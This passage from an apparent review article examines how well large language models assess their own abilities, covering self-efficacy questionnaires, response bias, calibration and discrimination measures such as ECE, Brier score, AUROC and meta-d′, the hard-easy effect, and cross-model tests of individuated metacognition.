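| Qwen3-30B | 10 | 30 | 26 | 27 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 19 | 23 | 22 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 19 | 19 | 21 | 21 |
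| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Average | 22.9 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.1 |

Each model took the questionnaire three times in each condition, and 95% of the ratings for individual statements were the same all three times. Shuffling the statements changed the total score in only one of the 40 combinations of model and condition.

All ten models answered every mathematics and social question correctly. Their summaries were less reliable, and most of the mistakes were in summaries of the medical note. Grok 4, which rated itself highest, and GPT-4o, which rated itself below average, also left out details from at least one of the other texts. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the self-ratings did not reliably reflect ability.

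After the first ratings, the researchers asked questions such as "Are you sure?" until the model said that it was certain. When models changed their ratings, the total fell by 1.3 points on average, which Jackson and colleagues interpret as mild overestimation in the first ratings. But the study does not establish what score a model should have, so it cannot show that the lower scores were more accurate. Gemma 3 27B went from 21 to 10 after three such questions. A total of 10 means that it rejected even the statement that it can usually find several solutions to a problem, which is hardly a more accurate description of a model that had just summarised three texts. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have changed their ratings only because the questions implied doubt.

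### Tests that were too easy

A ceiling effect occurs when a test is too easy to show differences in ability. Calculating a correlation involves dividing by the standard deviation of the scores, which is zero if everyone gets full marks. The mathematics and social questions therefore can't show whether self-efficacy follows ability across models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low self-rating and a perfect score, but any self-rating would have been paired with a perfect score. The tests were also so short that a model that normally gets 80% of such questions right has about an even chance of getting three out of three.

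On the remaining task, the summaries, Jackson and colleagues marked each one as acceptable or not, so a model could score only zero, one, two or three. Even with a finer measure, ten models are very few. If self-efficacy and performance correlated at +.38 across models, as Stajkovic and Luthans found across people, a study of ten models would find a statistically significant result only about one time in five.

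Jackson and colleagues also point to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where Gemini did best and Grok scored below 5%, the opposite of the models' self-ratings. This adds only two cases, and the paper identifies the Olympiad models only by family, so the versions may differ from the ones that took the questionnaire.

The study does allow a comparison within each model. The models did better on mathematics than on summaries, so self-ratings that reflected performance might be lower after the summaries. The totals were only 0.6 points lower on average, with four models lower, two higher and four unchanged. But it isn't clear that the ratings should have fallen, because the questionnaire's statements concern problems in general, not the three texts.

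### General and specific beliefs

Like Maddux and Kleiman, Bandura preferred task-specific scales to general ones. *Academic self-efficacy* explains that he also wanted questionnaires to cover different levels of difficulty. Almost every medical student can take a simple history, so asking about that would do little to identify who can handle a complicated one.

Results from students support the preference for specific scales. *Self-Efficacy in Habit Building* cites a meta-analysis by Richardson and colleagues in which grades correlated .28 with general academic self-efficacy and .67 with self-efficacy about specific academic performance. These correlations account for about 8% and 45% of the variation in grades. Part of the specific measure's advantage probably comes from memory, since students judging a familiar kind of challenge can recall how they did last time. Even the general measure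 was about academic work, so it was closer to grades than a scale about coping with life in general.

General scales are more useful for broad outcomes, such as optimism and quality of life. Even in people, it would be unsurprising if the General Self-Efficacy Scale failed to predict the quality of three summaries. A fairer test of the scale in models would compare scores with average performance on hundreds of varied tasks.

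Researchers have also written more specific questions for models. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) used six, each about a type of request that can expose a model's limits, and compared the model's answer to each question with its replies to actual requests of that type. One type concerns what a model knows about itself, such as whether it has memories from three years ago.

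In *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), twelve models worked on 38 kinds of task and, after every task, rated their effort, ability and several other things from 1 to 10. The researchers measured how often a correct answer had a more favourable rating than a wrong one. The best single rating, usually effort or ability, did better than confidence by 7 to 10 percentage points on average. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because the researchers picked the best of seven ratings after seeing the results. Ratings of self-esteem and the task's pleasantness predicted little. A model's statements about its effort and ability can therefore be informative when they refer to a particular task.

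### Stable answers and what they measure

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives repeatable answers, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes high reliability as necessary but not sufficient for high validity.

In Jackson and colleagues' study, the answers were stable only while the preceding conversation stayed the same. Qwen3-30B scored 10, the lowest possible total, with no task and 30 after three easy mathematics questions. Across the ten models, totals with no task correlated at only .06 with totals after mathematics, but the correlation was .80 without the two smaller Qwen models. So most models kept roughly the same position relative to the others, but the scores of those two changed greatly.

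Jackson and colleagues also report high values of Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the statements rank the respondents. Alpha was .92 with no task, .84 after mathematics and .79 after the social questions. The .88 they print for summaries should be about .81, the middle of its confidence interval. In people, such values would suggest that the ten statements measure the same thing, but a model's tendency to choose high or low numbers can also produce them.

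Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separated this habit from the trait itself by comparing statements with opposite meanings. A personality test might include both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while someone who tends to choose high numbers agrees with both. In their model, a respondent's averages are:

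positive statements = trait + bias

reversed statements = 2 × midpoint − trait + bias

Respondents with a high average on one kind of statement will have a low average on the other if respondents differ mainly in the trait, but a high average on both if they differ mainly in bias. If r is the correlation between the two averages, bias accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the differences between respondents. On neuroticism, r was −.82 for 20,993 people and +.68 for 56 models, so bias accounted for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of those between models. Across the five traits on this test, bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models. Five models chose the same number for every statement.

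These percentages can make the bias sound larger than it is, because they describe differences between models. If training has given the models similar traits, even a modest bias will account for most of the remaining differences. For two of the five traits, the typical bias of the ten proprietary models was about the same size as a typical person's. But when comparing models, it is still hard to detect a trait difference that is smaller than the bias.

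All ten statements on the General Self-Efficacy Scale are positive, so the average score can't separate self-efficacy from response bias. Meyer and colleagues found Cronbach's alphas of .85 to .96 in models on tests with few or no reversed statements, but almost no consistency between answers on tests with equal numbers of positive and reversed statements.

Qwen3-30B's score could depend heavily on how the statements are worded. With no task, it answered "Not at all true", which scores 1, to all ten statements, with the objection that effort doesn't apply to a system like itself. It might reject "I give up easily" for the same reason. If half the statements were reversed and it still gave the same answer every time, its total would be 25, the midpoint of the scale, instead of 10.

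### Human norms

The models' average of 23.6 was well below the human average of 29.6, which comes from 19,120 people in 25 countries and regions. The 40 model totals in Jackson and colleagues' table have a standard deviation of about 5.0, close to the human figure of 5.3. Jackson and colleagues report it as 9.78, which would mean that models' scores vary almost twice as much as people's.

To compare the averages, we need to know that the statements measure the same thing in people and models, a requirement called measurement invariance. Roughly, it means that we would expect a person and a model with equal self-efficacy to give the same ratings. *Position* (2025) argues that unless researchers test this, they can't interpret a model's score on a human test as they would a person's.

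At least one statement, about finding ways to get what you want when someone opposes you, probably fails the requirement. At least eight of the ten models rated it "Not at all true" in every condition. Agreeing with it is a sign of persistence in a person, but developers train models to defer to their users, so a model's agreement could be a sign that this training had failed. Jackson and colleagues say that models trained not to describe themselves in human terms may score lower for that reason, whatever their ability.

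Strict invariance may be too demanding a requirement. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in models, notes that researchers dispute it even for comparisons between countries, and that some widely used human questionnaires don't meet it. But that failure is also a reason to be careful with human norms. Average self-efficacy scores range from 20.2 in Japan to 33.2 in Costa Rica, which doesn't show that Japanese people are less capable. The models' average lies within that range. Researchers who relax the requirement still need other evidence that the scores mean the same thing, for example that they predict similar behaviour.

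### Questionnaires and behaviour

Some questionnaire studies of models report good validity. In *AI Psychometrics* (2026), answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 met most of the usual statistical criteria, and the newer models did better than their predecessors. A shared response bias can't easily explain all of this, because it would blur the distinctions between scales, which the answers preserved. Still, consistent relations among answers don't show that a model will act as it describes.

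Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested this with 11 models and both general and specific questionnaires. The general one measured broad personality traits, with statements such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious." The specific one asked about the behaviour the researchers were going to observe, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a gambling game. Each model answered and acted under 54 combinations of settings and instructions, so the correlations are within-model. For the specific questionnaire, they were:

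| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Stating and updating confidence | +.67 | +.53 |
| Giving in to others' opinions | +.47 | −.07 |
| Taking risks in a card game | +.22 | +.12 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 |

For the first three behaviours, the personality trait that best predicted behaviour had a correlation of only .06 or .07, even in the same conversation. The specific questionnaire's average correlation was +.40 excluding implicit bias and +.25 including it. This fits Bandura's preference for specific measures. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected a negative correlation for implicit bias, since people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it.

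The higher correlations within one conversation are poor evidence of self-knowledge, because the questionnaire can influence what the model does next. Each version described a policy, such as playing cautiously, and models tended to adopt the one they had just read. Their statements about giving in to others stayed fairly consistent from one conversation to the next (a correlation of +.59), but their behaviour did not (−.02). In separate conversations, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation overall. The result for confidence is the most encouraging for self-assessment, although Kocielnik and colleagues consider it provisional and say that a few models account for it.

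Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched the questions to the behaviour even more closely. They turned statements from human questionnaires into statements about the advice a model gives, then wrote dilemmas to test each one. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, but most of them recommended the impulsive option in more than half of the dilemmas. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because a rating of 3 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular percentage of dilemmas. However, models with higher self-ratings often did not rank higher on the behaviour, which is stronger evidence of a mismatch because comparing ranks doesn't require matching the two scales.

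### Questionnaires as self-description

Jackson and colleagues suggest a more modest use for the scale, as a measure of a model's "communication posture" more than its competence. GPT-5 accepted that it could make an effort, while Qwen3-30B rejected the idea, and models that explained their ratings more assertively tended to have higher scores. This could matter because users may trust a model more if it describes itself as capable, even if it is no better than one that claims less.

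The evidence for this use is still weak. The assertive language came from models' explanations of their own ratings, and a model that has just given itself a 4 will naturally write an explanation that supports that rating. The evidence would be more convincing if models with high scores also expressed less doubt in ordinary conversations.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' self-descriptions with their writing on other traits. It used a 100-item questionnaire written for models and had 151 people rate 2,500 samples of the models' writing. The two matched on only one trait, verbosity. The study therefore presents its questionnaire as a way to examine how training shapes a model's self-description rather than to predict behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* gives an example of such shaping. Models reported a rate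 of harmful behaviour for themselves that was 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the rate they reported for AI agents in general.

A developer could use a questionnaire this way to check whether a new version of a model reports higher self-efficacy than the previous one. Qwen3-30B's jump from 10 to 30 suggests that the developer would need to repeat the check after several kinds of conversation and include reversed statements.

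## Question-by-question tests of a single model

A self-efficacy questionnaire gives a model one total score, but a study that asks for confidence with every answer can compare thousands of a model's ratings with its results. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2022 Kadavath and colleagues distinguished judging a finished answer from predicting success. Most studies still ask for one of these two judgments and score the replies for calibration, discrimination or both.

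### Calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the usual measure of calibration, and Ghosh and Panday used it for their four models. It averages the distance between confidence and accuracy over bins of similar confidence:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in a bin and N is the total number of answers. An ECE of 0.10 means confidence differs from the success rate by ten percentage points on average.

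Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, uses two hypothetical models to show how expected calibration error (ECE) can favour the less informative one. Model A always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Model B is right 80% of the time, and it states 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, so its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16. A user who accepted only answers with at least 90% confidence would accept all of Model A's mistakes and none of Model B's.

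A model can lower its ECE in two ways, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. It can tell its right answers from its wrong ones and state its confidence accordingly, or it can give its average accuracy as its confidence on every question. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) notes that methods that flatten a model's confidence can bring ECE close to zero in the second way.

The Brier score makes it possible to separate the two. It is the average squared difference between confidence and the result, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts:

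Brier score = calibration error − resolution + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

In this formula, calibration error uses the squared bin differences, and resolution is how much accuracy varies between levels of confidence. Model A scores 0 − 0 + 0.09 = 0.09, and Model B scores 0.074 − 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.074. Model B has the better (lower) score despite its lower accuracy, because its confidence has higher resolution.

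Bhattacharyya and colleagues applied this split to their twelve models' ratings of confidence, effort and ability. Effort ratings had the highest resolution and the lowest calibration error. The resolution result is easier to interpret, because an effort rating of 7 out of 10 does not correspond to any particular chance of success, so the calibration error depends on how the researchers convert the rating into a probability.

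### Why discrimination depends on the task

The most common measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It has a simple meaning. Pick one of the model's right answers and one of its wrong answers at random. The AUROC is the chance that the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half, as in the formula in *SanSi* (2026):

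AUROC = P(right answer has higher confidence) + ½ × P(equal confidence)

A value of 0.5 means that confidence is useless for finding mistakes, and 1 means that it can be used to find them all. Model A scores 0.5 and Model B scores 1.

Real models can also rank differently on the two measures. In one comparison in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an ECE of 0.075 and an AUROC of 0.67, while Gemini 3.5 Flash had a worse ECE of 0.159 and a better AUROC of 0.75. *System Switch* (2026) tested models that make quick decisions and used the probability of a model's top choice as its confidence. Five of them were between 54% and 60% accurate, but their AUROCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.89. The best-calibrated models had AUROCs in the middle of that range.

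AUROC is independent of the overall level of confidence, but not of how good the model is at the task. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, shows why. Suppose a model has to decide whether film reviews are positive or negative. Each review produces an impression somewhere on a line, and the impressions from the two kinds of review form two overlapping bell curves. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is called d′:

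d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive reviews that the model labels positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative reviews that it labels positive. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve.

Now suppose the model assesses itself as well as possible. Its confidence depends only on how far the impression lies from the dividing line between "positive" and "negative". If that line is midway between the peaks and the model's accuracy is p, the AUROC works out at:

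AUROC = (Φ(d′/√2) − p²) ÷ (2p(1 − p))

Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve that lies below x.

| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC with ideal self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

All three models use all the information they have, yet their AUROCs differ by as much as 0.24. Mistakes on an easy task come mostly from borderline reviews, where confidence is low, but on a hard task misleading impressions are often strong too. McIntosh and colleagues encountered the same problem with people, whose insight into their puzzle answers rose with skill.

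Meta-d′ is a way to correct for this. It is the d′ that an ideal self-assessor would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio, a measure of metacognitive efficiency. An M-ratio of 1 means the ratings use all the information behind the answers, and 0.7 means some of it is lost.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave three models three tasks with two possible answers each. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The first task used 20,000 sentences and the others 10,000 each, and the models rated their confidence on each sentence from 1 to 5.

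| | d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5, speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5, missing "the" | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, speech or writing | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, missing "the" | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508, positive or negative | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
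| Mistral-Medium-2508, speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508, missing "the" | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

GPT-5's AUROC drops from 0.87 to 0.73 between the first two tasks, although its M-ratio stays the same. The two measures can also rank results in opposite orders. DeepSeek on the first task has a higher AUROC but a lower M-ratio than Mistral on the second.

Differences in d′ explain only part of the drop in AUROC. The models used the full five-point scale only on the first task, and coarser ratings produce more ties, which lower AUROC. With its M-ratio of 0.87 on the second task, GPT-5 would have reached an AUROC of about 0.80 if its ratings had been fine enough. The M-ratio is also an imperfect correction, as recent work in psychology has found that it still depends somewhat on ability and overall confidence.

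### Questions without two options

Most questions people ask chatbots don't have just two possible answers. If a model has to name the capital of Australia, for example, there are no "positive" and "negative" cases from which to calculate a hit rate. Some researchers therefore treat right and wrong answers as the two kinds of case and calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from the confidence ratings. Both numbers then come from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model's insight. Cacioli used this method in an earlier version of the paper but now rejects it.

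Cacioli's replacement is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

metacognitive information = I(correctness; confidence) ÷ H(correctness)

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and I is the part of it that disappears once we know the model's confidence. The result is 0 if none of the uncertainty disappears and 1 if all of it does.

The study tested four small open models, with seven to nine billion parameters, on 8,000 factual questions at seven settings of randomness. Confidence was defined as the average log-probability of the words in the answer, so these results concern an internal signal, not a self-report. On the 5,000 TriviaQA questions, metacognitive information ranged from 0.15 for Gemma-2, the most accurate model, to 0.30 for the base version of Llama-3, the least accurate.

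Earlier versions of the paper reported that less accurate models always had more informative confidence. This pattern came mostly from a grading error. The scoring program often rejected right answers that came inside longer sentences, and it missed 53% of one model's right answers but only 26% of another's. Correcting the error raised Mistral's accuracy from 43% to 56% and moved it from first to third place in metacognitive information. The rank correlation between accuracy and metacognitive information weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA and is zero on a second set of questions.

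Such an error can add bias as well as noise. If a program wrongly rejects long answers and a model has lower confidence in long answers, the model's confidence will seem to predict mistakes when it only predicts length. The corrected labels also contain errors, because 18% of the answers that the program still rejects are right.

Informative confidence is useful when a system can decline to answer. If each model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, accuracy would rise from 48% to 74% for the Llama-3 base model and from 63% to 80% for Gemma-2. Llama would gain more, but Gemma would still be the better choice because it would be more accurate.

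### The numbers models choose

Another limitation of stated confidence is that models use very few of the available numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. For each model, three values made up 78% to 92% of the ratings. GPT-5.2 most often chose 95, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose 100 on 68% of the questions. This clustering makes expected calibration error (ECE) unstable, because most of the bins are nearly empty and a small change in their boundaries can move a large share of the answers into a different bin.

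Changing the scale did not remove this pattern. When Dai and Wang allowed only numbers from 60 to 100, the models' ratings stayed near the top of the scale and became less informative. On a scale from 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B gave a number clearly outside the range 21% of the time.

Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, which gave all the models a higher M-ratio than the usual 0 to 100. For GPT-5.2, it rose from 0.92 to 0.95. But their formulas calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from how often right and wrong answers exceed a confidence threshold, the practice Cacioli rejects. The threshold may also partly explain the poor result for the scale from 0 to 5, where only a rating of 5 exceeds a threshold of 90%.

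Some of the reported figures are also hard to reconcile. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the questions where it stated 100% confidence and on 78% of all questions. If these figures came from a single set of questions, its AUROC could be at most about 0.6, but Dai and Wang report 0.79. They averaged over three tests, which could explain the difference only if the model behaved very differently on each.

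### Pooling easy and hard benchmarks

An AUROC can also be high because the test combines different kinds of questions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions from each of two benchmarks. On benchmark A it always states 90% confidence and gets 90 right. On benchmark B it always states 50% and gets 50 right.

| | Right | Wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A, confidence 90% | 90 | 10 | 0.50 |
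| Benchmark B, confidence 50% | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 140 | 60 | 0.74 |

Together, the two benchmarks give 140 × 60 = 8,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 90 × 50 = 4,500 of them, and the two are equal in 90 × 10 + 50 × 50 = 3,400. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is (4,500 + 1,700) ÷ 8,400 = 0.74. The pooled ECE is also zero. The model's confidence differs only between the benchmarks and can't separate right from wrong answers within either one, even though both measures make it look as if it can judge individual answers.

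This is Robinson's problem with benchmarks in place of states. The pooled figure is still correct, and someone who sends a model a mixture of easy and hard kinds of request benefits if its confidence is lower on the hard kind. But a programmer who sends it only programming questions would learn nothing from its confidence about which answers to check.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues pooled eight domains, from coding to moral judgment, to imitate an assistant that gets varied requests. Their main AUROCs therefore also reflect whatever the models know about how hard each domain is. The ranking of the ratings doesn't seem to depend on this knowledge, since effort was also most often the best predictor within single domains. *System Switch* addresses the problem more directly by reporting AUROC within question categories as well as overall.

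### The right number of questions, but the wrong ones

Yang and colleagues had models decide before answering whether to attempt a problem or pass it to a stronger model. To measure what a model could do, they let it try each problem five times, and counted a mathematics problem as solvable if at least one attempt was right. This standard is lenient because a problem that the model has a one-in-five chance of getting right on each attempt would count as solvable about two-thirds of the time.

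Untrained models attempted nearly everything, so Yang and colleagues trained them to decide better. One version of Qwen3-4B learned from explanations written by a stronger model. It attempted 82.4% of the mathematics problems and could solve 81.8%, which looks like excellent self-knowledge. But only 79.0% of its decisions were right. For 1,000 problems, these percentages imply the following:

| | Could solve | Could not solve |
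|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 716 | 108 |
| Passed on | 102 | 74 |

Two averages can match almost perfectly even when a model's individual decisions are poor. This model could have solved more than half of the problems it passed on, and it attempted more than half of the problems it could not solve. If it had attempted everything, 818 of its decisions would have been right instead of 790.

Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for each correct decision, worked better. It raised the share of correct decisions to 87.8% without reducing the model's mathematical ability. Training on bare labels reduced Qwen3-4B's mathematics performance to 13% of its original level. Yang and colleagues had to measure each model's ability again after training, because a model that has become worse at mathematics should pass on more problems.

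The mathematics problems came from three benchmarks, ranging from school exercises to competition questions, so a model could have scored well just by recognising which benchmark a problem came from. To test this, Yang and colleagues shuffled each model's decisions within each benchmark, which kept the number of attempts per benchmark but broke the link between decisions and individual problems. The real decisions beat the shuffled ones by 3.4 to 9.6 points on macro F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to the two kinds of decision.

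The models could therefore tell problems apart within a benchmark, but the shuffled decisions also did well. Qwen3-4B scored 80 after reinforcement learning, so its shuffled decisions must have scored at least 70, while random decisions at the right overall rate would score about 50. Telling the benchmarks apart can account for at least two-thirds of the model's advantage over chance. The test also doesn't show whether a model recognises its own limits or only which problems are hard for any model.

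Even so, the decisions were useful. When Qwen3-4B used them to choose which problems to pass to a model with 235 billion parameters, the combined accuracy was 80%, compared with 72% when it passed on the same number at random and 69% when it worked alone.

Models can also decline questions without special training. Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave them this option on the harder tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28% right when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, it was right on 32% of the questions it answered, and on 42% if it first considered its confidence, effort and ability. Declining at random would have left accuracy unchanged, so Claude must have declined a larger share of the questions it would have got wrong than of those it would have got right. It may have done this partly by avoiding whole domains, since these tasks also mixed domains. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy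 rose only from 52% to 53%, although its ratings did help predict which answers would be right.

### The hard-easy effect

People also show the hard-easy effect that GPT-4o showed across programming languages, and they may even underrate themselves on easy tasks. In an experiment in *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017), participants' confidence beforehand was too low for the first level of a task, which 87% of them passed, and too high for the two harder levels.

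Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, looked for the effect in 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, but the gap varied with the test. GPT-4o stated 86% confidence on logic questions from a law school admission test and answered 36% of them correctly. On science questions, it stated 92% confidence and answered 97% correctly.

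Luck can produce a hard-easy effect if researchers use a model's own results to decide which questions are hard. Suppose a model states 70% confidence on every question and has a 70% chance of being right on each, across ten topics. If each topic has ten questions, the model will average about 47% on its worst topic and 90% on its best. It will seem overconfident by 23 points on the "hard" topic and underconfident by 20 on the "easy" one, although its calibration is perfect. Juslin, Winman and Olsson showed in 2000 that the effect in people almost disappears once researchers control for how they selected the questions, according to the news site ActuIA.

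*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-4.1 nano had to choose between Alzheimer-type decline and depression in invented patients. Its worst result was for moderate Alzheimer-type cases with conflicting evidence, where it was right 44% of the time with 73% confidence. But that group had only nine trials (three cases, each in three wordings), and it draws attention because its accuracy was the lowest of twelve groups. The weakness may well be real, but the 28-point gap probably overstates it.

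GPT-4o's 50-point gap on the logic questions is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error on 86 questions is about ten points. But the logic and science tests differ in many ways besides difficulty, and the logic test isn't hard for every model. OpenAI's o3 got 97% of the same questions right and was underconfident, with a confidence of 82%.

Michael and colleagues therefore designed LifeEval, which varies only the difficulty. Each prompt gives an American's sex and an age the person has reached, and the model guesses the age at death. It also gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Life tables from the US Social Security Administration provide the real probability. The models' stated probabilities averaged 34% for the one-year range, where the real figure was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year range, where it was 92%.

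In LifeEval, difficulty is 1 minus the best possible guess's chance of success, which is calculated from life tables and doesn't depend on any model's answers. Difficulty is still nearly 1 minus accuracy, because most models guess close to the best age. They scored about 54% on average, and a perfect guesser would score 57%. But the scores are probabilities from the same tables rather than outcomes for particular people, so luck can't create a false effect.

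Michael and colleagues measured the effect as the slope of overconfidence on difficulty:

| | Score | Mean confidence | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.996 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.874 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.604 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.327 |
| o3 | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.180 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.053 |

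If a model always makes the best guess, its accuracy falls by one point for every point of difficulty, so the slope is 1 minus the number of points its confidence falls. Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly changed with difficulty, while DeepSeek-R1's fell by almost one point for each point of difficulty. The five models marketed as reasoning models had an average slope of 0.17, compared with 0.73 for the other six. The hard-easy effect in LifeEval is therefore real, but much weaker in some models than in others.

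Some models may have done well because they remembered the life tables. Michael and colleagues had another model check for this, and it found clear use of specific table values in 71% of DeepSeek-R1's replies and half of o3's. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a low slope even though almost none of its replies showed such use.

LifeEval is a good test of whether models adjust their confidence to difficulty, but a limited test of self-knowledge. Nobody can predict a stranger's age at death to within a year, so a model can state a low probability of being right based on what it knows about human lifespans. To state a low probability for a logic question that other models can solve, it needs to know something about its own ability.

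## Several models on the same questions: self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty

When a model has low confidence on a question and then gets it wrong, its confidence may reflect the limits of its own ability, or only that the question resembles those most models get wrong. The shared difficulty signal is the part of a model's confidence that reflects how hard a question looks to any model. This signal can produce good calibration and discrimination without any self-knowledge, just as an experienced teacher can predict which exam questions a stranger will miss.

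A hypothetical example shows why studies of one model at a time can't separate self-knowledge from a sense of difficulty. Models A and B each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly, and before each question they say whether they expect to succeed. The table counts how often they say yes.

| | Both right (40 questions) | Both wrong (40) | Only A right (10) | Only B right (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
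| Sense of difficulty: A says yes | 40 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Sense of difficulty: B says yes | 40 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Self-knowledge: A says yes | 35 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Self-knowledge: B says yes | 35 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Each says it can answer 50 of them and gets 45 of those right, then says it can't answer the other 50 and gets 45 of those wrong. Average confidence, average accuracy and the within-model correlation of +.80 are the same whether the models have self-knowledge or only a sense of difficulty. The two explanations differ only on the 20 questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. With self-knowledge, the model that gets the question right is the confident one, whereas with only a sense of difficulty, both models say they can answer the same questions, regardless of which will succeed. To tell the two apart, researchers have to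 give several models the same questions and compare them question by question.

### Twenty models and six benchmarks

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested 20 models from seven developers, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2, on the same questions. The six benchmarks covered general knowledge (SQuAD, without its usual reading passages), academic subjects (MMLU-Pro, without the answer options), contracts (LegalBench), competition mathematics (MATH and OmniMath) and scientific programming (SciCode). Each benchmark supplied 421 to 1,000 questions. Before attempting each question, the model gave a brief explanation and answered yes or no to whether it could answer correctly without further help.

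Moran and Whiting first looked for a shared factor, a single scale of apparent difficulty that would explain most of the models' answers. Two models can share this scale and still answer differently, because one answers yes up to a higher level of difficulty. Their disagreements then all go one way, since that model answers yes to every question the other does and to some harder ones. The tetrachoric correlation uses this pattern to estimate how similar the models' underlying signals are. One factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in these signals on SQuAD and 48% on MMLU-Pro. It accounted for only 25% on MATH, but the method's assumptions failed on the mathematics and programming benchmarks, so those figures are exploratory.

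A shared factor doesn't rule out self-knowledge. The models also tended to succeed on the same questions, and one factor explained about 68% of the variation in their SQuAD results. Even perfectly accurate self-reports would therefore agree on most questions.

The more direct test is what Moran and Whiting call pairwise calibration. When A says yes and B says no, does A do better? For each pair of models, they correlated the difference in confidence with the difference in results across questions, using a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. The covariance between the two differences shows what the test measures:

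cov(confidence A − confidence B, result A − result B) = own(A) + own(B) − cross(A, B) − cross(B, A)

Here own(A) is the covariance of A's confidence with A's results, and cross(A, B) is the covariance of A's confidence with B's results. The total is zero if each model's confidence predicts the other's results just as well as its own.

The average tau was .037 on SQuAD, .025 on OmniMath and .072 on MATH. These values are small, but the scale makes them look smaller than they are. Suppose two equally accurate models differ in confidence on 30% of questions and in results on an independently chosen 30%. Even if the more confident model always did better when they differed in both, tau would be only about .28. A tau of .037 would mean that the more confident model did better in about 57% of those cases, compared with 50% by chance.

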